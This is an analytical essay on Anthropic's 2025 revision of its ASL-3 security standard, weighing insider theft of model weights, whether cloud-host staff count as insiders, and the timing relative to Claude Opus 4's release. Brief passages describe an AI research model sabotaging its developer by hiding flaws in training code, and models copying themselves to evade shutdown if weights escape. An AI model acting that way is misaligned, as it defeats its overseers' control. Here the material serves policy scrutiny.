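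Each employee's chance of attempting a theft also probably rises with the price a buyer would pay, and a more capable model is worth more. An engineer who would refuse a modest bribe might consider a very large one, or might face threats from someone who badly wants the model. The same 75 people could therefore become a greater risk as models become more capable.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had worked mainly on the policy since January 2025, defended the company's view of the risk in his reply to Habryka's criticism. He wrote that at this level of capability he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups, and that keeping out most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain the threat. He also thought that protecting the weights against people with authorised access added relatively little, because the company had its own reasons to vet them.

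His first point is a reason why a theft might not lead to an attack. A small terrorist group would struggle to break into Anthropic or recruit one of its engineers, while the people best able to steal the model would mostly want it for money, espionage or research. For an insider's theft to cause a biological attack, the model would usually have to pass from someone who could steal it to someone who wanted a weapon. The need for that transfer reduces the danger, though it could happen through the kind of leak Greenblatt describes.

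But this defence would justify a looser standard than the one Anthropic adopted, not just the exclusion of some insiders. ASL-2 security already aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers. If that is enough for a CBRN-3 model, the model hardly needs the additional protection against organised criminals and corporate spies that ASL-3 requires. Karnofsky was writing in an online discussion and may not have intended such a precise comparison.

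Anthropic's self-interest is useful but incomplete protection. The company would lose valuable technology in a theft, so it has good reason to check whom it trusts with the weights, but most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will spend less on preventing theft than the public would want, which is much of the reason to have a safety policy.

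Greenblatt conceded much of the argument about weapons, and he did not think temporarily lower security for Opus 4 was a very big deal. He roughly guessed that the AI models of the time would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year without any safeguards. He also noted that the threshold was meant to be somewhat conservative, so a model could trigger ASL-3 before it was clearly dangerous.

For Opus 4, the three premises about weapons hold reasonably well if the group with access was small. Uncertainty about the model's risk also supports Anthropic's argument. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, more than nine months after it had stopped being able to show that the risk was low. The possible harm from a leaked copy of Opus 4 was worth guarding against, but there was probably only a low chance that an insider would steal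 the model, it would spread, and someone would then use it successfully.

### Theft of a model that can do research

The premises about AI research did not immediately apply to Opus 4, because Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace a junior researcher, but they mattered for its successors. Anthropic was concerned that a model doing research inside the company might pursue its own goals, for example by hiding a flaw in the code that trains the next model. It could do this from Anthropic's own computers, so preventing theft would not stop it.

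Anthropic took this danger seriously enough to study it separately, publishing a pilot report on sabotage risk that relied mainly on evidence from Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Its later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded threats in which people intentionally do harm. That limit is sensible for a report on sabotage, but it is no reason to dismiss the danger of people deliberately misusing a research model.

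When Anthropic created the AI research threshold in October 2024, it stated a different concern, that AI progress would outrun the company's ability to assess the risks. A stolen model could speed up research wherever someone ran it. Anthropic did not explain in the changelog why this concern no longer counted, or why theft mattered so little at a threshold that mainly required a standard for preventing it.

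Greenblatt's objection rests on that earlier concern. He argued that a model a little beyond this threshold could seriously accelerate AI research, because it would work faster and more cheaply than people and be better than any human at some narrow tasks. A hostile or less careful developer that obtained it could build more powerful models sooner, without Anthropic's precautions. A thief could make this possible by selling the weights to a single developer, without publishing them.

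How much the buyer gained would depend on its computing power and how far behind its own model was. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so a group with few chips could not make full use of thousands of artificial researchers. A developer whose own model was only three months behind would gain about three months. The theft would matter most if the buyer were a well-equipped developer that was far behind or especially careless.

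Greenblatt anticipated the objection that other companies would soon build or release equally powerful models anyway. He answered that Anthropic had meant its policy to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed something similar. By that standard, a developer can't justify weak security by pointing out that others have weak security too. The objection is stronger as a prediction of how much harm one theft would cause, since a stolen model adds little harm if the buyer could download a similar one.

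The danger of sabotage by its models also gives Anthropic a reason to keep strong controls on insiders. A model that does an engineer's work may have an engineer's permissions, so it resembles an insider with access to the weights. Limits on outbound data, code reviews and records of who used the weights could hinder both the model and a human insider. Anthropic included weight security in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In its policy, it had also raised the possibility of models running copies of themselves in operations that would be hard to shut down. A model could do that outside Anthropic's systems only if its weights got out.

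A model can therefore sabotage its developer without any theft. Theft could still be important at the AI research threshold, because sabotage is only one of the dangers Anthropic had identified there.

### One standard for the whole range

In the changelog, Anthropic referred to the dangers at CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4, the points at which a model first needs ASL-3 security. But the same standard had to protect every later model until one reached the ASL-4 threshold. Greenblatt's most important objection was that even a perfect argument about a model that had just reached CBRN-3 would therefore not justify the standard for much stronger ones.

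For weapons, the range extended from helping people with an undergraduate science degree up to the far more demanding CBRN-4 threshold, which Anthropic defined as the ability to help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A model just short of this threshold might give a small group of trained biologists a great deal of help. They would not need the model to be widely available, because a private, unmonitored copy would serve them well.

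The premise that danger requires many users therefore weakens as models approach CBRN-4. The comparison with jailbreaks also becomes less reassuring, since a group with enough money and skill to use such a model is more likely to be able to pay for a theft.

The range was even wider for AI research. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which combines training computation with improvements in methods, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A model would reach the AI R&D-5 threshold when two years of such progress happened in one, or roughly 1,000-fold growth (35²). Anthropic required only ASL-3 security for a model that could replace a junior researcher but had not reached that threshold.

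Greenblatt guessed that a model at the bottom of this range would speed up AI research by about 1.5 times, and that one at the top might speed it up by around 5 times before Anthropic had to move to ASL-4. His figure of 5 can be consistent with Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers may have to work much more than twice as fast to double the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified its later version of this threshold in April 2026, confirming that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

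A model that speeds up research several times over would be extremely valuable to a rival developer or a government. Greenblatt expected states to be strongly motivated to steal it, and he pointed out that even ASL-4 security would not withstand their most determined efforts. He suggested requiring ASL-4 as soon as a model reached AI R&D-4. Anthropic's standard, as written, would instead have let the company keep such a model without promising to stop engineers with access from stealing it, whether or not a state was involved.

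This problem was no longer remote when Anthropic retired version 2.2. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4 but that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

Waiting for full automation may also be too late. The AI evaluation organisation METR conducted an outside review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, titled *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. If so, some of the danger from a stolen research model begins below the threshold.

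Placing a model within such a range is also becoming harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in its models' capabilities. The company was therefore less confident in its assessment of a strong internal model than in earlier ones. A developer in this position could keep using security meant for the bottom of the range after its models had moved well above that level.

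Anthropic could have strengthened its security before the policy required it to. It could also have narrowed the exclusion. The policy already attached different safeguards to different thresholds, so Anthropic could have excluded insiders with access for models that had reached only CBRN-3 and kept the older, broader promise for models that had reached AI R&D-4. That would have matched the evidence about Opus 4 without extending the exclusion to models that would be far more valuable to steal.

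## Whether staff of cloud companies count as insiders

Anthropic defended its exclusion of some insiders partly by saying that few employees could steal the weights. But Claude also runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff can reach the machines. Because Anthropic did not define "insider" in version 2.2, readers disagreed about whether it had promised to stop cloud staff or had exempted them.

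Oliver Habryka set out the problem in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Zach Stein-Perlman had raised it publicly more than two months earlier, and Habryka had privately sent Anthropic much the same argument a month or two before publishing. He went public on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, after the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage voiced concern about the arrangement.

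### Habryka's argument

Habryka began with the list of attackers in scope, which includes corporate espionage teams. The list does not exempt such teams at the companies that host Claude. He did not think the insider exclusion applied to them, because everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

He also considered whether cloud companies fall under the exclusion of about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing. The exclusion fits them badly, because a company that owns the data centre does not need a new software flaw to gain access. He also thought that if Amazon and Google were skilled enough to be on that list, many other organisations would be too, and Anthropic could not have put the number at about ten.

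Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions of their clouds, and Microsoft was about to offer it too, so Habryka inferred that copies of its weights were stored in a large number of ordinary data centres. He doubted that these sites had the extra precautions of the high-security clouds that cloud companies run for governments.

Habryka argued that a senior executive at a cloud company could order that a team be given physical access to the machines, and that Anthropic would have little ability to check independently what happened there. Computers are very hard to protect from someone with unlimited physical access, so he thought a competent team could take the weights without much difficulty. If so, Anthropic was not "highly protected" against an attacker on its own list, and was probably in breach of its policy.

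Only the first step of Habryka's argument is based on published wording. The others are inferences about data centres he had not inspected and contracts he had not seen, which is why he put "probably" in his title.

He complained that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised. He wanted people to notice this and put their effort into forms of governance that do not rely on companies holding themselves to their own policies. He did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He had long thought its security commitments were unrealistically demanding, and he was not sure that good security at Anthropic was good for the world, since companies might race less to build models that rivals could steal.

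In a postscript, Habryka made a more serious charge with less confidence. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now reach the weights. That would be a breach however "insider" is defined, because such attackers would need no help from Microsoft. But he relied on Microsoft's general reputation, which is weak evidence about the particular machines that run Claude.

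### How Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first. He wrote that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, that "cloud environments are no different", and that it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even if a senior executive wanted to. He agreed that Anthropic was complying if so. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly by email that the 14 May revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed his concerns. Clinton added some comments off the record.

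The two answers are compatible, but together they are less reassuring than the first one alone. Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere and still lack protection against a cloud host's staff if the standard excludes them from the threats it covers. Habryka had asked whom the protections would stop, but Clinton's public comment was about where they applied.

Karnofsky then wrote that Habryka's scenario was out of scope and that the May revision made this clear. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

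Habryka replied that this reading led to absurd results. If receiving the weights makes someone an exempt insider, Anthropic could send an unencrypted copy to a competitor's chief executive, ask for a promise not to use it, and still comply with its policy whatever the executive did next.

Karnofsky later explained that he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights, though he could not say why the footnote was worded more broadly. Far fewer people have that access than can reach the machines that run Claude. A data-centre technician, for example, can replace parts in one of those machines without having permission to read anything stored on it.

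Habryka saw that this revived his original argument, because if people without authorised access were not exempt, Anthropic had to be highly protected against them, including when an executive sent them. Karnofsky accepted that they were not exempt. He wrote that he considered the attackers in scope to include partners' employees who had physical access to machines but no authorised access to weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he cautioned that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

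Karnofsky had at first relied on wording to argue that Anthropic did not have to stop this kind of theft. By the end, he was making a factual claim that, in most cases, it did have to and probably could. Habryka thought this claim was unlikely to be true but did not see how to make progress on it, and the discussion ended there.

### What the word can reasonably cover

The discussion produced three readings of the exclusion, which treat the staff of a hosting company differently.

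| Reading | Host's staff who can reach the machines but may not read the weights | Host's staff with authorised access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders are Anthropic's own staff and, at most, its contractors (Habryka) | Covered | Covered |
| Insiders include partners' staff, and access to the machines is enough to exempt them | Excluded | Excluded |
| Insiders include partners' staff, but only authorised access to the weights exempts them (Karnofsky's later account) | Covered | Excluded |

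The text of version 2.2 mostly supports Habryka. The footnote explains the words "internal employees", which few people would use for an Amazon technician. An appendix on the older ASL-2 measures covers vendors under "supply chain" and employees and the insider-risk programme under "workforce". The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria in a partner's environment that "may have a different set of safeguards". That requirement would lose much of its purpose if everyone who worked with the partner's machines were exempt.

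Anthropic announced publicly that ASL-3 was suited to defending against sophisticated non-state attackers, which also gave readers no reason to suspect that the standard left out a skilled team at a large technology company.

Karnofsky had some support from ordinary usage. He cited the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources. This definition can include another company's employees. He also thought the category was natural, because people with authorised access are hard to guard against for similar reasons wherever they work.

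RAND's report on securing model weights, which Anthropic had drawn on, does not settle whether staff of cloud companies count as insiders. A participant in the discussion searched the report and found that one passage gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which implies there are others, but almost every other passage mentions only employees.

Habryka reported talking to between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and said the conversations left him thinking Karnofsky's reading was idiosyncratic. He also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, whose answers supported his own reading. Both are weak evidence, because he chose the people and chatbots have no information about what Anthropic meant beyond the document they are given. Habryka estimated a 75% chance that a neutral judge would side with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, though he was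 not confident.

The numbers in this dispute are also guesses. Habryka first estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people were excluded, rather than the 50 to 100 he had assumed. Karnofsky then clarified that the exclusion was limited to authorised access. After that, Habryka said hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive to get the weights, then acknowledged that it might be only tens.

The reading that exempts anyone with access to the machines is the hardest of the three to defend, even though it follows the footnote's definition of a sophisticated insider most literally. Under it, each new hosting agreement would add people whom Anthropic no longer had to guard against, many of them working for its competitors. Habryka's example of the chief executive applies fully to this reading.

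It applies less to Karnofsky's later account, because Anthropic decides whom to authorise and has good reasons to keep the group small. Habryka also came to accept that permission to use the weights for some purpose is different from the ability to take them. But the policy did not limit how many people Anthropic could authorise at a partner company, or how senior they could be. Habryka was surprised to learn that anyone at these companies might have such permission. If top executives had it, the exclusion would cover the people best placed to order a theft and profit from it.

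### Whether a host could take the weights

Under either reading that covers a host's ordinary staff, compliance depends on how well Anthropic could protect a model on someone else's computers. A participant in the discussion other than Clinton and Karnofsky made the most detailed public argument that it could do so, pointing to Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software on which Amazon's cloud servers run. The participant gave no affiliation in the discussion and claimed no inside knowledge of Anthropic's arrangements.

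Amazon designed Nitro so that its own operators cannot access customers' data. An ordinary server has an administrator account that can override its restrictions. According to the commenter, Nitro has no such account, even for maintenance, and its restrictions are built into tamper-resistant hardware. The security consultancy NCC Group had reviewed the system and found "no gaps" that would compromise Amazon's claims, and no indication that an employee of the provider could get that level of access to any host machine. The commenter concluded that Habryka had confused physical access to a server with the ability to use it.

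This is good evidence that one kind of thief, a dishonest technician acting alone, would struggle to steal model weights. The technician would have to defeat a system that Amazon built to stop such attempts and that an outside firm had examined. The evidence also counts against Habryka's less precise remark that data-centre executives could more or less walk up to the machines.

NCC Group's conclusion is weaker evidence about the attacker in his main argument, who acts with the company's backing. As the commenter quoted it, the conclusion concerned what an employee could do within the system that Amazon operates. A team with an executive's support could have time, equipment and the help of engineers who know the design. The review also examined Amazon's system in general rather than the machines that run Claude, and it did not cover Google or Microsoft. The commenter offered Amazon as an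 example of any competently run cloud company, which assumes that the other two are equally well protected.

Habryka's main evidence on the other side was a paper that Anthropic itself had released on confidential inference, which keeps a model's weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. That hardware must prove which software it is running before it receives the key, so the model's owner can refuse to unlock the weights on an altered machine. The aim is to let a developer use another company's computers without trusting that company's staff.

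According to Habryka, most of the measures in the paper were not yet standard practice in data centres. He took the paper's publication as a sign that Anthropic's own cloud providers did not fully meet the recommendations either, since the company would otherwise have had less reason to make them.

That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A company can publish advice for the whole industry after adopting much of it, and a customer as large as Anthropic may be able to negotiate protections that others do not get. Habryka acknowledged that Anthropic might have arranged something new with its hosts, though he thought it unlikely. The paper also describes what it would take to rely on hardware instead of trust, and Anthropic could fall short of that and still be well protected by other means.

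A critic had pressed this last point in an earlier exchange with Habryka about Stein-Perlman's comment. The critic said that cloud customers often have to trust their provider to some degree, and that they compensate with other safeguards, such as guarded buildings, limits on who can obtain keys, and checks on the provider's procedures. The critic understood that Claude's weights already ran in a locked-down environment, and noted that the same companies host top-secret data for the US government. Habryka had not analysed any of these safeguards, so the critic thought he had not shown they were insufficient.

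Habryka replied that the facilities for secret government work are separate from the ordinary ones where he believed Claude ran. He said nobody he had talked to in computer security thought that data in use in a normal data centre would be safe from the executives who controlled the centre. He offered a bet at two-to-one odds, to be settled by an independent expert. One or two Anthropic employees he had spoken to did not seem to think the company could withstand such an attack, but they were not up to date on its security, so their reaction is weak evidence.

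The critic was right that Habryka had not proved a breach. But the policy required Anthropic to document its protections on partners' systems, so it was not up to outsiders to find the flaw. Anthropic may have had evidence that would fully rebut Habryka's claim, but it had not published any. Karnofsky's assurance was only his impression, and he had not reviewed the details.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably well protected against theft by a lone employee of Amazon, and perhaps of the other hosts. Habryka has the stronger technical argument about theft by a team with the host's backing, but only on general grounds, because neither he nor his critics described the protections on any machine that ran Claude.

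### Why a host might try

Most people who disagreed with Habryka thought the scenario far-fetched, whether or not the hardware allowed it, and he agreed that it was unlikely. He guessed a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of such work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think it worth trying to steal a competitor's weights by such means within the next year. His figure for Anthropic alone would presumably be lower, since the 6% covers any competitor. He gave no data for either number.

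Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, argued on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught stealing Claude's weights than it could gain from them. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing the weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was below 10%.

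The expected gain would then be 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value. At a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would be worthwhile only if exposure cost the company less than 30% of its value. Habryka thought such conditions could arise within months. But these assumptions favor his argument, because a well-resourced company would not necessarily gain that much from a rival's model, and the calculation leaves out what would happen to the people involved.

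Hodak raised the same objection, arguing that the theft would almost certainly be a crime and that executives could go to prison. He did not think anyone would treat it as a business calculation. Habryka's counterexample was Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller gain. That case shows that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud, but not that they do so often. Amazon and Google also had another reason not to attempt the theft, since both had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

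A low chance of a cloud host trying to steal Claude's weights matters much more for how dangerous the arrangement was than for whether Anthropic kept its promise. The standard required Anthropic to be highly protected if attackers tried. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic had not limited this requirement to attackers with a strong motive. He added that if it had, the hosts would be the last companies to leave out. Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so they have more use for Claude's weights than a carmaker would.

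Karnofsky's better reply was that theft by Google would add little to his main concern, the danger from individuals and small terrorist groups. He argued that Google would not use a stolen model to make a biological weapon and would have strong reasons to keep the copy secret. Habryka found this reasonable and thought Anthropic could fairly decide not to guard against its largest American competitors, but he objected that its policy did not make that decision clear.

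### Proposed fixes and the 2026 rewrite

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the text, and his first choice was an explicit exemption for the major compute providers. Failing that, Anthropic could use a different word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". The exemption is the best option because Anthropic would be stating openly that it trusted these providers, and customers and regulators could then judge whether that trust was justified. A definition in a footnote could have the same legal effect but go unnoticed, as the original definition largely had.

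Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also concluded that writing a policy as specific as version 2.2 was probably a mistake, because nobody could be confident in advance which details would matter for reducing risk. Habryka replied that a less detailed policy could still be less ambiguous. He was right in this case, since one more sentence would have prevented most of the dispute.

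Anthropic replaced the policy three months later. Even a precise definition of "insider" in the new text would apply only from 24 February 2026, so it would be weak evidence of what the company meant in May 2025. Under the new policy, Anthropic planned to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering its security controls and its models' abilities, which gave it a regular occasion to explain its arrangements with hosts. GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that these reports still rely largely on the company's own account. To learn whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft could copy Claude's weights, outsiders would need results from someone who had tested the machines with a host's level of access.

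## The timing of the revision and the question of compliance

Anthropic narrowed the insider-threat scope of its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard on 22 May. The timing led critics to suspect that the company had lowered a standard it could not meet. That suspicion combines three charges: that Anthropic broke its policy, that it changed the policy to avoid breaking it, and that outsiders have no way to tell. The first charge depends on what security Anthropic had on a particular date, while the second depends on the company's reasons and could be true even if no breach occurred.

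### When the obligation began

Anthropic may have needed ASL-3 security well before release day. The requirement took effect once Anthropic determined that it could not show a model to be safely below a threshold. From then on, it was not allowed to store the model under the older protections, even before releasing it.

If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to either adopt equally strong interim measures or delete the weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures but had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic expected it would rarely have to delete weights, because faster or simpler protections would usually be available.

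In the policy, Anthropic promised to "act promptly" but set no deadline in days. The policy also did not specifically require Anthropic to tell the public that it was relying on interim measures. Those measures had to match the version of the policy in force. Until 14 May, they had to protect against "most insider risk", including risk from engineers with access to the weights, but from that date they could exclude those engineers.

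It is not entirely clear when the obligation starts. Researchers may realise weeks in advance that their tests will not clear a model, but under the policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision after receiving a Capability Report. Anthropic said only that testing and the decision should "ideally" finish within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Read literally, the policy allowed the company to postpone the obligation by delaying the decision.

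### Greenblatt's inference from the eight-day gap

Ryan Greenblatt suspected that when Anthropic found it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, its security met the new standard but not the old one. He asked why Anthropic would otherwise have changed the standard. If Anthropic made that finding before 14 May, it might have been out of compliance until the revision took effect.

Whether he was right depends on two facts: the date of the finding and the strength of the security at the time.

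| Date of the finding | Security met version 2.1 | Security met only version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 May | Anthropic complied | Anthropic broke its policy, unless interim measures or deletion closed the gap |
| 14 May or later | Anthropic complied | Anthropic complied because of the revision |

Greenblatt acknowledged several ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

- **Temporary measures:** Anthropic may have met the old standard for a while with protections that were too costly to keep. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until it changed the policy.
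- **A late security assessment:** An extra check may have revealed a weakness after Anthropic believed it was ready, leading it to use temporary measures until the revision. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on such a late check.
- **A late decision:** Anthropic may have made its finding only after the revision, and so no more than eight days before the release. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, and thought that delaying tests until a revision had lowered the standard would be especially bad.

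Anthropic could have had nearly everything ready and left the formal decision until last, despite the amount of work required before the release. It had to finish its weapons tests, check that the model did not need ASL-4, write a Safeguards Report and share the results with the board and the Trust, but it could do some of this in parallel. It had also decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give its next top model ASL-3 protections anyway. Leaving the formal decision until last would satisfy the wording of the policy, even if staff had known for weeks what the decision would be.

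The timing of the footnote's amendment is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic had revised its policy on 31 March without changing which insiders the standard covered. It amended the footnote separately 44 days later, shortly before releasing the first model to which the footnote applied. The reason may be innocent. To write the Safeguards Report, staff had to compare their controls with the exact wording of the standard, and they may have noticed only then that it required more than they thought necessary. But the same comparison could also have revealed that Anthropic was not meeting the standard.

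The most useful evidence for distinguishing these histories would be the date of the capability decision, the date when someone first proposed the amendment, and the version of the policy against which Anthropic assessed its security. Any interim plan sent to the board and the results of security tests from before 14 May would also help. Anthropic appears to have published none of this.

On the public evidence, the breach Greenblatt described is possible but unproven. If Anthropic made the decision on 15 May, there was no such breach, however weak its security had been the day before. If it made the decision on 1 May, outsiders could not tell whether there was a breach without knowing what protected the weights over the following two weeks.

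### Evidence that Anthropic lowered the standard to meet it

The closest thing to inside evidence came nine months later, when Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that there had been confusion about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought the company was aiming for a lower standard that did not cover sophisticated insiders.

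Karnofsky considered the higher standard "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". He thought Anthropic probably met the lower standard, and would have met it even without measures such as its limits on outbound data. These were his own views, not the company's.

His account suggests that the revision brought the policy closer to what Anthropic could achieve by the time it needed ASL-3. Anthropic argued in the changelog that the dangers did not warrant protection against these insiders. It did not mention timing, so readers of the changelog had no way to know that time was a problem. Both reasons could be sincere, since a company may decide that a protection it cannot build in time is also not worth building.

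Karnofsky's account does not establish a breach. He did not say when Anthropic made its finding about Opus 4 or whether the company temporarily used stronger measures. The higher standard he described may also have been stricter than version 2.1 required.

The confusion he described allows a more charitable reading, in which the revision settled an internal disagreement about what the standard meant. But if the old text was merely ambiguous, Anthropic could have called the update a clarification. It presented the change as a new exclusion and noted that it had previously excluded only one narrower group explicitly.

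Karnofsky also objected to treating every loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable, and wanted people to judge changes on their merits. He argued that rigid commitments can divert staff from more valuable safety work or lead them to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. This is a good reason to let companies drop requirements that turn out to be mistaken.

But Karnofsky also described the first goal of such policies as pushing developers to work urgently on safeguards. He expected this pressure to come from the embarrassment a company would feel if it fell short of a standard it had publicly associated with safety. That works only if lowering the standard is embarrassing too. If a company can amend a footnote a week before a release and call the change minor, it can escape much of the embarrassment without finishing the safeguards.

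Greenblatt expected Anthropic's leaders to do what they considered best, whether by working within the policy, editing it in defensible ways, or openly loosening it and citing others' weaker precautions. He did not expect clear-cut, deliberate violations. The second charge, that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid breaking it, fits his expectations and is better supported than the charge of an actual breach. The evidence is still circumstantial, because nobody has published the discussions that led to the amendment.

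Greenblatt thought the immediate stakes were modest and that other companies had weaker security commitments. He judged OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about as likely as Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold, with much worse safeguards. Possible noncompliance still worried him, especially if a company did not report it. The same kind of policy was supposed to govern much more dangerous models, and people have less reason to trust a company about a serious breach if it has concealed a harmless one.

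### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) wrote in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had dropped one of its earliest promises. In September 2023, Anthropic had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It was now treating a model as ASL-3, but Lovely found no public definition of ASL-4 in its policy.

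An Anthropic employee called this false. They said that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them before release and described the tests in the system card.

Much of the disagreement was over the word "define". Version 2.2 contained the thresholds that determine when a model needs ASL-4, but few details of the safeguards Anthropic must then use to protect it. Anthropic gave little beyond the aim that ASL-4 security should prevent theft by states, and wrote that it planned to add more information later. The employee was therefore right about the thresholds, and Lovely was right that Anthropic had not worked out the level as a whole.

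The employee named the thresholds as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, but in version 2.2 AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security. The research threshold that required ASL-4 was AI R&D-5. This error does not change the result, because a model that could not replace a junior researcher was also well short of dramatically accelerating AI progress.

After Anthropic contacted him with a similar correction, Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had covered more than thresholds. The company had also promised to define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, before it trained ASL-3 models. The policy now included no such detailed tests. The system card did describe tests for CBRN-4, but Anthropic published it with the finished model, too late for the tests to serve as advance warning.

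Anthropic had dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, not in the footnote revision of 14 May. It wrote in the changelog that it would no longer commit to defining the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. It argued that thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the old promise added unnecessary complexity. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

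Anthropic did not break this promise by releasing Opus 4, because it had withdrawn the promise 52 days earlier. A reader of Lovely's article suggested another defence, that Anthropic had only treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without determining that it was one. That defence is weak, because the rule for unresolved cases existed to give them the same consequences as confirmed ones.

Anthropic did not make the change easy to find. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog shows that Anthropic dropped the commitment in March 2025. Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 on its policy updates page mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Lovely later updated his article to note that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from that page, did discuss the change.

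Lovely considered the security revision the more significant retreat. He was probably right, because the revision reduced the protection Anthropic had promised for a model it was about to release. The missing details of ASL-4 would have mattered most to outsiders trying to judge whether Anthropic was preparing for later models.

### How Anthropic could amend the policy

Lovely asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, citing the requirement that the board approve changes in consultation with the Trust.

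That requirement prevented one executive from rewriting the policy alone. Anthropic also had to publish each change before it took effect, but the procedure had no minimum notice period. It did not stop the company from lowering a standard while a model awaited release. The board had to consult the Trust but could overrule it.

Lovely also questioned whether the Trust had the influence Anthropic had promised. He cited a report in *TIME* that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, and noted that Anthropic's website listed only four directors in May 2025. The number of directors alone does not show how many the Trust had chosen.

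The policy contained a more demanding way to lower safeguards. Anthropic could relax its own safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

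Anthropic did not rely on this clause in May 2025. It argued that the excluded protection was unnecessary, so an ordinary amendment was enough and the additional duties did not apply. The two routes have different purposes, but a company that wants to avoid attention has a reason to prefer the ordinary one. A 30-day notice period for any weakening would have reduced that advantage. Anthropic would have had to either release Opus 4 under the old footnote, with interim measures if necessary, or wait.

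Anthropic deserves credit for keeping a public record of its policy changes. Greenblatt praised its policy updates page, which let him compare the two versions of the footnote, though he noted that it offered a marked-up copy only for the latest change. By May 2026, Anthropic provided marked-up copies of version 2.2 and of versions 3.1 to 3.3, as well as the full text of every earlier version. Outsiders could see what Anthropic had changed and when, but not what its security was like before or after the change.

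### Who could check

Employees were the people most likely to notice if Anthropic was falling short of the old footnote, but their anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had probably just helped to rewrite that footnote.

Anthropic did not publish its detailed rules for such reports until December 2025. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by the AI whistleblower support initiative AIWI, staff submit anonymous reports through an outside company's software, and complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. Anthropic had not committed to publishing regular figures on the number of reports it received or their outcomes.

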